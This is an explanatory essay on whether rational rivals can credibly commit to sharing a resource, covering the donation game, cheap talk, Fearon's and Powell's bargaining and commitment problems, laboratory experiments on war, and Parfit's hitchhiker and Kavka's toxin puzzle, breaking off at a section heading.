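# Whether a rational agent can credibly commit to sharing resources with a rival it cannot fully verify

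## What would a credible commitment to share look like?

A commitment is a step an agent takes now that fixes or limits what it will do later. The agent may be a person, firm, state or computer program. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a promise or threat is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. A rational agent picks the option it expects to serve its own goals best. Those goals can be anything, so a rational agent need not be kind or honest.

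Rivals who could divide a resource peacefully often lack a credible commitment to share it. Both would do better by sharing than by fighting over it, but each worries that the other will take everything when it gets the chance, and neither can fully verify the other's reasoning, aims or future conduct. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe the same difficulty between buyers and sellers who fear that a deal will go awry, between ruling elites and challengers whose promises they cannot trust, and between great powers during an abrupt shift in strength. They distinguish this problem from misunderstanding, because two sides that have all the facts can still fail to cooperate if neither can bind itself.

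### The sharing game

Suppose an agent and its rival each choose whether to share a resource or seize it, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival shares | Rival seizes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent seizes | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

All four cells follow from one rule: sharing lowers the sharer's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 3. If both share, each gets 2. If only one shares, the sharer loses 1 and the seizer gains 3. Game theorists call this a donation game. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, define it with a cost *c* and a larger benefit *b*. The payoffs are *b* − *c* each for mutual sharing, *b* for a lone seizer, −*c* for a lone sharer, and 0 when neither shares. Here *c* is 1 and *b* is 3.

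The sharing game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces that game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of the two prisoners for an audience of psychologists.

The situation is a dilemma because seizing gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the rival does. If the rival shares, the agent gets 3 by seizing and 2 by sharing. If the rival seizes, the agent gets 0 by seizing and −1 by sharing. Seizing therefore *strictly dominates* sharing, even for an agent that is unsure what the rival will do. If the agent thinks the rival will share with probability *p*, and its own choice cannot affect that probability, it expects 3*p* − 1 from sharing and 3*p* from seizing. The difference is 1 for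 every value of *p*, so a better forecast of the rival's choice would not change the agent's own choice.

When both sides reason this way, both seize and both get 0. This outcome is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Both would prefer mutual sharing, which gives them 2 each (mutual sharing *Pareto-dominates* mutual seizure), but if both are sharing, either can get 3 by seizing instead.

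According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Neither player has to suspect the other of malice or even know what the other wants, so removing suspicion would not by itself remove the problem.

### Why an unsupported promise changes nothing

One side could simply say "I will share". Economists call such a statement *cheap talk*, meaning a message that takes no money or effort to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) applies two tests to messages about what a speaker intends to do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to follow through. In the paper's example of a message that passes both tests, Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is driving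 to. They want to eat together, so she has no reason to mislead him, and if he believes her, she has a reason to go there.

"I will share" fails both tests. The rival's sharing raises the speaker's payoff by 3 whether or not the speaker also shares, so an agent that plans to seize would make the same promise. If the rival believes the promise and shares, the speaker earns 3 by seizing and only 2 by sharing. Even if the promise is honest and the rival fully believes it, the rival still does better to seize.

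Talk can still be useful, and Farrell and Rabin reject outright the view that it is worthless in general. They also note that people lie less than the theory predicts, and that in experiments with moderate stakes many behave as though they would rather cooperate if the other side does. Without assuming goodwill, Song and colleagues simulated populations in which agents could signal an intention to cooperate, condition their choice on the other's signal, and copy whoever earned more. When any agent could meet any other, defectors took over once agents strongly favoured copying higher earners. Signals sustained cooperation when each agent dealt only with four fixed neighbours on a grid, but mainly in mild dilemmas, up to a ratio *c*/(*b* − *c*) of about 0.3. In the sharing game that ratio is 0.5. Local imitation also differs from a single encounter between two rational rivals, where a bare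 promise has no effect.

### When one side shares first

Commitment is easiest to see when the two sides act in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses David Hume's classic case, in which one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but they feel no kindness for each other and harvest alone, losing their crops "for want of mutual confidence and security".

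Suppose two sides, First and Second, take turns in the sharing game with the same payoffs, and Second sees First's move before choosing. If First shares, Second gets 3 by seizing or 2 by sharing, so it seizes. If First seizes, Second gets 0 by seizing or −1 by sharing, so it seizes again. First anticipates this and seizes, because sharing would leave it with −1. Both get 0. Seeing First's move perfectly doesn't change the outcome, because the last mover still gains by seizing after the other side has shared.

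Second would also do better if it could remove its own option of seizing after First has shared. First would then share, and Second would get 2 instead of 0. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled having this idea as a graduate student: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A means of binding oneself is called a *commitment device*. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft devices, which attach a penalty or reward to an action, from hard ones, which make the action impossible, as when an invading army burns its boats and so cannot retreat.

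The payoffs also determine how credible Second's promise must be. Suppose First thinks that Second will keep its word with probability *q* and will seize otherwise. First's expected payoff is then 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, from sharing and 0 from seizing, so it should share if *q* is above one third. In a general donation game the threshold is *c*/*b*, which rises with the cost of sharing. At a cost of 2.7 and a benefit of 3, First would have to be more than 90 per cent sure. First never needs to be certain in this model, but it must be close to certain where misplaced trust would be ruinous.

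### Promises, threats and conditions

A promise commits its maker to something the other side wants, and a threat to something the other side wants to avoid. Both need credibility when carrying them out would hurt the maker. Unlike a threat, a promise still has to be carried out after it has influenced the other side as intended.

Second's best policy in the two-step game combines a promise and a threat. "If you share, I will share" is a promise, and keeping it means accepting 2 when 3 is available. "If you seize, I will seize" is a threat, and it needs no support because seizing is already Second's best reply to seizure. In this game, only the promise is hard to make credible. Actual players can show the reverse pattern. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with human or AI partners, found that they kept promises to cooperate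 in 94 to 98 per cent of cases but carried out threats to punish in only half. Repetition probably matters a good deal, because breaking a promise or punishing a partner can lose a player the benefits of later rounds.

Whether a commitment is conditional matters more than how firm it is. Suppose an agent binds itself to share no matter what, and the rival knows this for certain. The rival can then get 2 by sharing or 3 by seizing, and it can seize safely because the agent will share either way. The agent gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would have had with no commitment.

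Now suppose the agent binds itself to share *if and only if* the rival does. The rival then gets 2 if it shares and 0 if it seizes, because the agent would seize in return, so sharing is its best reply. Dafoe and colleagues make the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma in general, which one player can resolve with a conditional commitment but not with an unconditional one.

No unconditional commitment solves this problem. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, discuss a 2009 model by Renou in which a player commits by restricting itself to a subset of its actions. In the sharing game, a player can commit to sharing, commit to seizing, or keep both actions available. Seizing is the rival's best reply to either commitment, and keeping both actions leaves the original game unchanged.

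Conditional commitments are harder to build. The rival must be able to see that the agent has bound itself, and the agent (or its commitment device) must be able to tell whether the rival is sharing. When both sides choose at once, this requires predicting a choice that depends on the agent's own. If two agents each adopt the rule "I do what you do", they can satisfy it by both sharing or by both seizing, and the rule doesn't determine which happens. If one agent's rule is to copy and the other's is to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both rules. Programs that read each other's code are one attempt to make such rules well defined.

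Zhu and colleagues avoid the circularity by adding a step. Each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals, and accepts or declines the resulting plan, which binds them only if everyone accepts. If both propose sharing, accepting yields a payoff of 2, while declining returns both to the original game and its payoff of 0, so mutual sharing becomes an equilibrium. But their model assumes a device that enforces the accepted plan. Without one, each rival needs some other reason to believe the other will share.

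### What a rival may be unable to check

Before relying on an agent's promise, a rival might want to verify four things: the agent's decision procedure, its goals, its strength, and whether the agent that signs the deal will be the one that acts on it. Verifying here means checking evidence rather than taking the agent's word for it.

The decision procedure is the code, or its equivalent, that turns the agent's situation into an action. Checking it fails when the agent can change what it will do without changing anything the rival observes. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call such a change an undetectable deviation. Their simplest example is testing. A rival that sees only how a program behaves on trial inputs learns nothing about how it behaves on other inputs, which may include the real encounter.

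An agent's goals matter because they may change its payoffs. An agent that would suffer a loss of more than 1 from breaking its word prefers to keep a promise, and a rival that knew this could safely share first. But checking goals fails because agents with quite different goals have the same reason to claim trustworthy ones, and often the same reason to behave well until betrayal would benefit them.

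Strength matters when the two sides bargain over the size of each share, but not in the sharing game, where the payoffs are fixed. An agent can usually demonstrate its strength, at some loss to itself, but its claims alone are not evidence because it gains by exaggerating. Farrell and Rabin give the parallel case of a job applicant who wants the better-paid post whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

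The last check is whether the commitment will hold over time. Even a flawless inspection of the agent that signs is not enough if that agent can later change its mind, or if something else acts in its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this doubt about players whose intentions are fully visible. It notes that a rival that can read an agent's intention perfectly still has no reason to expect the agent to carry it out if the agent would gain by ignoring it. The rival needs to see an intention that the agent cannot revise.

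A commitment to share has to be credible to the rival, because only the rival's beliefs affect the rival's choice. Suppose Second has bound itself to answer sharing with sharing, but First thinks the chance of this is one in five. First seizes, Second seizes back, and both get 0, just as if Second had never bound itself. The rival therefore needs evidence that would probably look different if the promise were false. Mere assurances don't meet this standard, but the rival doesn't need to see everything. The commitment must also hold for as long as the agent could gain by breaking it. In the two-step game, that is a single move. For a resource that two sides will draw on for decades, it is the whole period, during which either side's code, goals and strength may change.

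## Why do rational rivals fail to share when both would gain?

The sharing game fixes in advance what each side receives. Real rivals usually also have to agree on the size of each share, and either can fight for the whole resource if it dislikes the offer. Fighting uses up part of what is at stake, so some division should leave both sides better off than a fight. Political scientists have studied why rivals fight anyway mostly in the case of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked what could stop two rational states from finding a bargain that both prefer to fighting, and concluded that essentially two answers hold up. His reasoning also applies to any two sides that can fight each other and have no higher authority to enforce their agreements.

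### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a resource of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, in the same units as the resource. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from a fight, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*.

Take a peaceful split that gives A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers it to fighting if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, that is, if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

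With *p* = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, A expects 0.5 from a fight and B expects 0.3. Both do better than fighting if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7. A split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, for example, gives each 0.1 more than a fight would.

The range exists even when one side has good reason to attack. Suppose A now holds only 0.3 of the resource, so it would do better by fighting than by leaving things as they are. Many explanations of war stop at this point. But B could offer A a share of 0.55, which both sides prefer to a fight, so we still need to explain why B doesn't offer it or why A turns it down. Fearon makes the same complaint about appeals to anarchy, the lack of any authority above states. Anarchy explains why A is free to attack, but not by itself why the two sides fail to settle first.

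The argument makes three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it exactly. Second, neither side prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. If both dislike risk, the range gets wider. Third, the two sides can divide the resource finely enough to reach a split inside the range. Fearon thinks these assumptions are mild for most disputes, and he looks for the causes of failure elsewhere.

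### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

The bargaining range depends on how strong each side is and how much it would suffer in a fight. If the two sides disagree about their relative strength, they may not see a range that exists. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, and B puts its own at 0.7. If fighting costs each side 0.1, A holds out for at least 0.8 and B for at least 0.6, so no split of a single unit satisfies both. This happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of fighting.

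Two rational agents need a reason to disagree like this. Fearon relies on the economist John Harsanyi's principle that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. If their estimates differ, at least one must have private information, meaning facts about its own strength, costs or aims that its rival does not know. This only partly explains the disagreement, because each side should realise that the other's confidence might rest on something it can't see, and both could gain by sharing what they know and finding the range. A full explanation also has to show why they don't simply tell each other.

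Rational rivals fail to share because each side also wants a bigger share. Suppose both agree that *p* is 0.6, and A's cost of fighting is 0.1, but A doesn't know whether B's cost is 0.1 or 0.3. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with a fight. B will let A have up to 0.7 if its cost is 0.1, and up to 0.9 if its cost is 0.3. A can therefore demand 0.7 without risking a fight. If it demands 0.9, a high-cost B will accept, but a low-cost B will fight, which leaves A with an expected 0.5. If A puts the chance of a high cost at 0.6, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74, on average. This is more than 0.7, so a rational A demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of a fight.

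B can't remove the risk by announcing its cost. A high-cost B would also claim a low cost to bring A's demand down to 0.7, so A has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon shows that in his version of this game, a free announcement does not change the risk of war, provided A does not choose among demands at random.

To be informative, an announcement must involve a sacrifice or risk so great that a weaker or less determined side might not want to make it. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and staking a leader's standing at home on a threat. But actions that meet this condition often make a fight more likely. A determined state can show its determination by running a risk of war that a less determined state would not run, and sometimes war results.

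Fearon's historical cases show both parts of the difficulty. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to give such warnings whether or not it meant them.

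Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about 50 percent, even if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimated chances of winning added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about how a decade of reform had improved its own army. According to Fearon, most historians of the case think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working. Even a method of disclosure that the rival fully trusted, such as a program proving facts about its own code, would solve only the first of these problems where strength depends on secrecy.

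Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information helps explain why rivals fight but explains some conflicts poorly. Of 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually have a fair idea of what the other can do and how determined it is, so it's hard to see what they could still be learning.

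Powell's other example is the lead-up to the Second World War. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what its rival would settle for always prefers to concede it, however large the concession, because conceding avoids the losses of fighting. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made larger and larger concessions. As it became surer of his aims, it became less willing to concede. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, better information should have brought a settlement closer.

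### The commitment problem when power is shifting

Fearon's other explanation is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side has anything to hide. To isolate the problem, Fearon assumes that each side knows the other's strength, costs and motives, and that the motives never change. The most important case is a shift in power, where one side expects the other to grow stronger.

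Suppose two sides, A and B, have one unit of the resource to divide in each of two periods, and A is the declining side. If they fight in the first period, A wins with probability *p*₁, and the winner takes both units. If they fight only in the second, A wins with the lower probability *p*₂, and the winner takes only the second unit. A fight in either period reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*.

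By fighting now, A expects 2*p*₁ − *a*. To see the most that A could hope for from peace, start with the second period. B could then fight and expect 1 − *p*₂ − *b*, so it will not accept less than that. At most *p*₂ + *b* of the second unit remains for A. In the first period B can be as generous as possible and let A have the entire unit. The best peace A can count on is therefore worth 1 + *p*₂ + *b*, and A fights now if

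2*p*₁ − *a* > 1 + *p*₂ + *b*.

Let *p*₁ be 0.9, *p*₂ be 0.2 and both costs be 0.1. A expects 1.7 from fighting now and at most 1.3 from peace, so it attacks. B then has a one in ten chance of winning and expects 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1.

| Outcome | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Fight in the first period | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Binding deal: A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1 in each period | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Best deal for A that B would actually keep | 1.3 | 0.7 |

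Both sides would do better under the binding deal than by fighting, and the same is true of any binding deal that gives A a total between 1.7 and 1.9. The bargaining range therefore still exists, and its width exactly equals what the two sides would together lose by fighting.

B's promises don't help because B will gain by breaking them in the second period. A can get 1.7 by fighting, so even if it has received all of the first unit, it needs at least 0.7 of the second for peace to be as good. B would keep only 0.3 by honouring that promise. By then it can get 0.7 by fighting, or 0.9 by demanding it, because A can now expect only 0.1 from a fight. Both sides can foresee this, even if B is sincere when it makes the promise.

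B loses the most from its own lack of credibility. It ends up with 0.1 when a binding promise could have given it 0.2 or more, so it would gladly accept some limits on what it can do later. Inspecting B's present aims, however closely, would not change A's decision. The declining side in this model wants to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. Fearon stresses that it does not fear the rising side will attack it later.

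Whether A attacks depends more on how far its chance of winning will drop than on its current strength. If that chance stayed at 0.9, peace could be worth up to 2 to A, and it would not attack. With *p*₁ at 0.9 and fighting costs of 0.1 for each side, A attacks only if it expects its chance to fall below 0.6. Higher costs also make A less likely to attack, but with the original drop from 0.9 to 0.2, the combined cost of fighting would have to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.6 for A to prefer the best available peace.

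A longer future makes A more likely to attack, because B can hand over the first unit only once. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.55 to 0.35. With one later period, A expects 1.0 from fighting and could get up to 1.45 from peace. With four later periods, all decided by a fight now, A expects 2.65 from fighting and at most 2.5 from peace, so it attacks. A longer future usually makes cooperation easier in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it means that more of the resource will be divided on terms set by a stronger B.

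Fearon points out that a declining side, such as A, would keep more of its bargaining power if it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms. With the numbers above, this threat could raise A's share of the second unit from 0.1 to 0.3. B would fight rather than concede more, so the threat cannot get A the 0.7 it needs.

A more promising remedy is for B to give up some of its future strength. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to transfer or limit the sources of its new power, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A transfer of strength can be credible even when a promise about future shares is not, because it changes what B could gain by fighting. If B could keep A's second-period chance of winning at 0.65 instead of letting it fall to 0.2, peace could be worth 1.75 to A, just enough to prevent the attack.

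### Powell's general condition

The two-period example is one case of a broader result. Powell considers any situation where two sides divide a stream of benefits over time, cannot commit to future divisions, and can each use force to secure a share, though doing so destroys some of the total. He then asks when a shift in power must lead to a breakdown.

Let *V* be the total value still to be divided, and let *M*A(*t*) and *M*B(*t*) be what A and B could each secure for themselves by using force at time *t*. Let *δ* be the weight that the sides put on the next period compared with the present one. If B is the rising side, bargaining breaks down when

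*δM*B(*t* + 1) − *M*B(*t*) > *V* − [*M*A(*t*) + *M*B(*t*)].

The left side measures how much B's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what A and B together save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the growth in power is larger than the surplus. In the two-period example, with no discounting, B can secure 0.1 by force now and 0.7 in the next period, a gain of 0.6. The surplus is 2 − (1.7 + 0.1), or 0.2. The difference of 0.4 equals the gap between the 1.7 that A could get by fighting and the 1.3 that B could credibly offer.

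Powell proved the condition in a 2004 paper, where he found the same mechanism in models of coups, democratic transitions, long civil wars and preventive war. In the 2006 paper he extended it to some cases that look different at first, including an advantage to striking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A needs at least 0.65 of the resource to hold back. B needs at least 0.45, which leaves at most 0.55 for A. No division removes both sides' temptation to attack, although there are still peaceful divisions that both prefer to war.

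On Powell's account, a first-strike advantage is also a shift in power. A side that negotiates instead of striking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so loses power by waiting. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. The prospect of meeting again does little to restrain them if the loser won't survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts, though, that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause wars on their own, since European states had been at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. A smaller advantage can still narrow the range of stable deals and leave less room for mistakes about the other side's resolve.

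Powell also considers rivals that are not single agents. A faction that governs one side may reject a good settlement if peace makes it more likely to lose office. Its domestic opponents would gain from the settlement and could in principle compensate the faction, but they can't credibly promise to do so once they are in power. In that case, a credible agreement between the two leaderships depends on credible promises within each side.

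Rivals can also fail to share because guarding a deal costs more than fighting. In the single-period example, fighting costs the two sides 0.2 in total. If each had to spend 0.15 on arms to keep the other from attacking, and fighting would spare them that expense, peace would cost 0.3 in total and no split would leave both better off than fighting. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

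### Resources that rivals cannot split, and resources that make them stronger

Fearon allowed for a third explanation, that some things are hard to divide, though he found it less convincing. Two princes can't each have half a throne, and if the only choices are all or nothing, both may fall outside the bargaining range. He was doubtful because rivals can usually get around this by paying each other, linking the dispute to another one, taking turns, or drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts.

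Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A fight over an indivisible object is a lottery that destroys some of the prize, so the rivals could instead hold a lottery with the same odds without destroying anything. If A's chance of winning is *p* = 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1, a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A draw with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Before the draw, both prefer it to fighting.

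But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing and can still expect 0.3 from a fight. A knows this, so it has little reason to rely on the draw. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. The argument is convincing as long as both sides care only about who gets the object and what each side loses in the dispute. If people would regard a lottery over a holy site as an insult, it is worth less to them than the arithmetic implies, and the rivals may reject it even with perfect enforcement.

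Resources that add to their owner's power create a different difficulty. If A gives B a strategic hill, B also gains a better chance of winning any later fight, which it can use to demand more. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Here A's own concession lowers its chance of winning, whereas in the two-period model that chance fell for outside reasons. A might be willing to give up the hill if B would demand nothing more, but B can't credibly promise that.

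This need not lead to war. In a 1996 model by Fearon, which Powell describes, the rising side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the declining side indifferent between accepting and fighting. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the declining side keeps accepting. The two sides stay at peace, even though the rising side would break any promise to leave the first division alone.

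War becomes possible when power shifts abruptly, for instance when one side concedes a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause a war if the sides are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on how the model treats losses from fighting. If fighting always destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, the probability of winning must jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to guarantee a fight. When fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, that threshold is 25 percentage points. Rivals may therefore do better to transfer such a resource in small steps, so long as no single step gives one side a decisive advantage.

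### What laboratory experiments found

Researchers can rarely separate private information from commitment problems in historical wars, because most rivals have both at once. Quek (2015) separated them in the laboratory in *Rationalist Experiments on War*. Pairs of players acted as Country A and Country B and bargained over a prize of 10 points. A proposed a division, and B either agreed or started a war. If B agreed, the game moved to a second stage, in which A was stronger and confirmed its demand. A war in the first stage gave each side 5 points, and a war in the second gave A 7 and B 3, minus each side's costs of war.

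Quek varied enforcement and information. With enforcement, the computer held A to its first proposal, and without it A could raise its demand in the second stage. With public information, the players knew that each side's cost was 2. With private information, each knew only its own cost and that the other's was a whole number from 0 to 4. According to the instructions printed with *Rationalist Experiments on War*, the full session had 17 rounds, players changed opponents after every round, and each point was worth 50 cents in nine rounds the computer picked at random.

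In the public-information game, the theory predicts that with enforcement, A asks for 7 and B accepts 3, the amount it would get from a war. Without enforcement, B foresees that A will ask for 9 in the second stage and leave it with 1, so it fights at once for 3. Quek found that the commitment problem did sharply increase conflict, but that private information made no significant difference to the rate when power was shifting.

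The commitment result is the stronger of the two, although the design makes war somewhat more likely. B received nothing from A's first offer until the second stage confirmed it, so A could not compensate B in advance. In Fearon's model, the rising side can hand over everything in the first period, which sometimes prevents war.

The null result for private information is harder to interpret. Without enforcement, theory predicts war whether or not costs are private, so private information should make no difference. With enforcement, Quek predicted some risk of war, because a B with a cost of 0 or 1 might reject A's demand. But the printed instructions give a player's own cost as 2 in the private version as well. An A with that cost does best by demanding 6 or 7 points, each of which yields an expected 5.4 points, and a B whose cost is also 2 has no reason to reject either demand. If all the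 players had this cost, private information had little chance of causing a war in the experiment. The result therefore does not show that secrecy matters little between real rivals.

Later work supports the commitment result in a weaker form. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) built a different two-stage game, close to the two-period model above, in which the declining player could fight now or accept the rising player's offer. Theory predicted peace when the rising player could commit to its second-stage offer. Conflict did fall, but much less sharply than predicted. Free-form messages between the players and repeated play with the same partner also reduced it. Preventive wars almost disappeared when fighting was very expensive and the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage.

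These results suggest that people sometimes trust promises that a purely self-interested player would break, and sometimes fight over offers that such a player would accept. Abbink and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on settling disputes. In one, side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. In another, even a nonbinding coin flip reduced conflict somewhat, which is more than we would expect from selfish players based on Powell's argument.

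In an earlier experiment, *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had subjects play Fearon's model with different chances that the game would continue. Bargaining broke down more often when continued play was likelier, especially once subjects had gained experience. This seems to conflict with Abbink and colleagues' finding that repeated play with one partner reduced fighting, but their subjects replayed the whole game with the same partner and so could build reputations across power shifts. In Tingley's game, a higher chance of continued play meant that the power shift put more at stake.

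Experiments like these, often run with students, can show whether people respond to the incentives in the model, but not how often states or other powerful rivals will fight. Quek acknowledges that laboratory subjects are not a sample of national leaders and that no experiment can reproduce the stakes of a war. He suggests that higher stakes might make people less trusting, in which case the laboratory would understate the commitment problem. That is plausible, but very high costs also discourage fighting, as they did in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues.

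### Conflicts that end in agreements

Many wars end in negotiated settlements, which seems hard to reconcile with the commitment explanation. If two sides could not trust any agreement when the fighting started, why would they trust one a few years later, when they have more reasons to hate each other?

Fighting can change the conditions that create a commitment problem. In the two-period example, A attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.9 to 0.2. Suppose A learns from a bad campaign that its present chance is only 0.6. Fighting for two units is then worth 1.1 to A, and B can credibly offer up to 1.3. Or suppose the war destroys the source of B's expected growth, so that A's chance would fall only to 0.8. B can then credibly offer up to 1.9, while fighting is worth 1.7 to A. In either case the two sides can make a deal that was impossible before, even though neither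 has become more honest. An outside power that arrived to enforce the terms would also make a deal possible.

A settlement is therefore compatible with either a commitment problem or private information as the cause of the war. Private information fits because fighting teaches each side about the other. The two explanations differ in what should change shortly before the agreement. If private information caused the war, the sides should settle once their estimates of strength and resolve converge. If a commitment problem caused it, they may keep fighting for years after those estimates converge, until the expected shift in power shrinks, the costs of fighting rise, or someone can enforce the terms.

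## Is it rational to keep a promise after the rival has kept its own?

In the two-step sharing game, suppose First has already shared. Second promised to share in return, and must now choose between keeping its promise for a payoff of 2 and breaking it for a payoff of 3. First can't take its share back, nobody will punish Second, and Second has already gained all it could from the promise.

The choice can be easy if the two expect to deal again. Suppose another round follows each one with probability *w*, and First stops sharing for good once Second breaks its word. Second expects 2/(1 − *w*) from always keeping its word and 3 from breaking it now, so it should keep its word if *w* is at least one third. But the threat of losing future sharing gives Second no reason to share in a round it knows is the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if both sides know the number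 of rounds, nothing they do in the second-to-last round can affect the last, so they have no reason to share there either, and so on back to the start. Real people play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. The choice is hard in a single deal or the last deal of a series.

### The hitchhiker and the toxin

The standard example, which decision theorists call *Parfit's hitchhiker*, comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, Parfit's car breaks down in a desert, and he offers the only passing driver a large reward for a lift home. He can pay only once he gets there. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell and drives off, so Parfit is stranded because he always does what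 is best for himself. The driver is in First's position and the hitchhiker in Second's.

The hitchhiker wouldn't need to lie if he could sincerely intend to pay. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) explains why he may be unable to. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and the money arrives the next morning, before the time for drinking, so nobody has to drink the toxin to get paid. The rules forbid hypnosis, side bets and other arrangements that would create a new reason to drink.

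In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person is offered money for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant toxin the next afternoon, whether or not they then drink it. By the afternoon the money will be in the bank or it won't, and drinking can't change that. A rational person will then have no reason to drink, and can work this out at midnight. Someone who is sure they won't drink can't intend to. Kavka concluded that we form intentions because we have reasons to do the intended act, and can't form them just to get a reward for having them. Belief is similar, since a reward for believing something doesn't make it look true.

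A Second that takes its best option at every moment is in the same position. It can foresee that it will seize, so it cannot sincerely intend to share, even though the intention would be worth 2 to it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must choose this way.

### Causal decision theory and outside help

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* judges each act by what it would cause. Once the hitchhiker is home, paying would lose him money and could not cause the ride, so he doesn't pay. Defenders of the theory accept that such agents get stranded, but reply that anyone who has reached home ends up richer by not paying. They say agents who would pay do better overall only because drivers favour them, and by then the driver has already chosen. Parfit agreed that the later payment would be irrational, but thought it could be rational to make oneself trustworthy.

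A causal agent can remedy this by obtaining a commitment device before the ride. In the sharing game, Second would give up any amount less than 2 to have one. The device also makes First's job easier, because First can inspect it instead of judging Second's character. But a device may be unavailable, as in the desert, or forbidden, as under Kavka's rules.

Second would also take the 3 if it followed *evidential decision theory*. An evidential agent judges an act by how well things are likely to go given that it performs the act, so it counts correlations as well as effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how evidential and causal decision theory recommend different acts when players choose at the same time and reason alike. If one player's sharing is strong evidence that the other will share, an evidential agent shares, while a causal agent seizes because its choice has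 no influence on the other's. But once First has visibly shared, seizing is no longer evidence about what First did.

### Constrained maximisation

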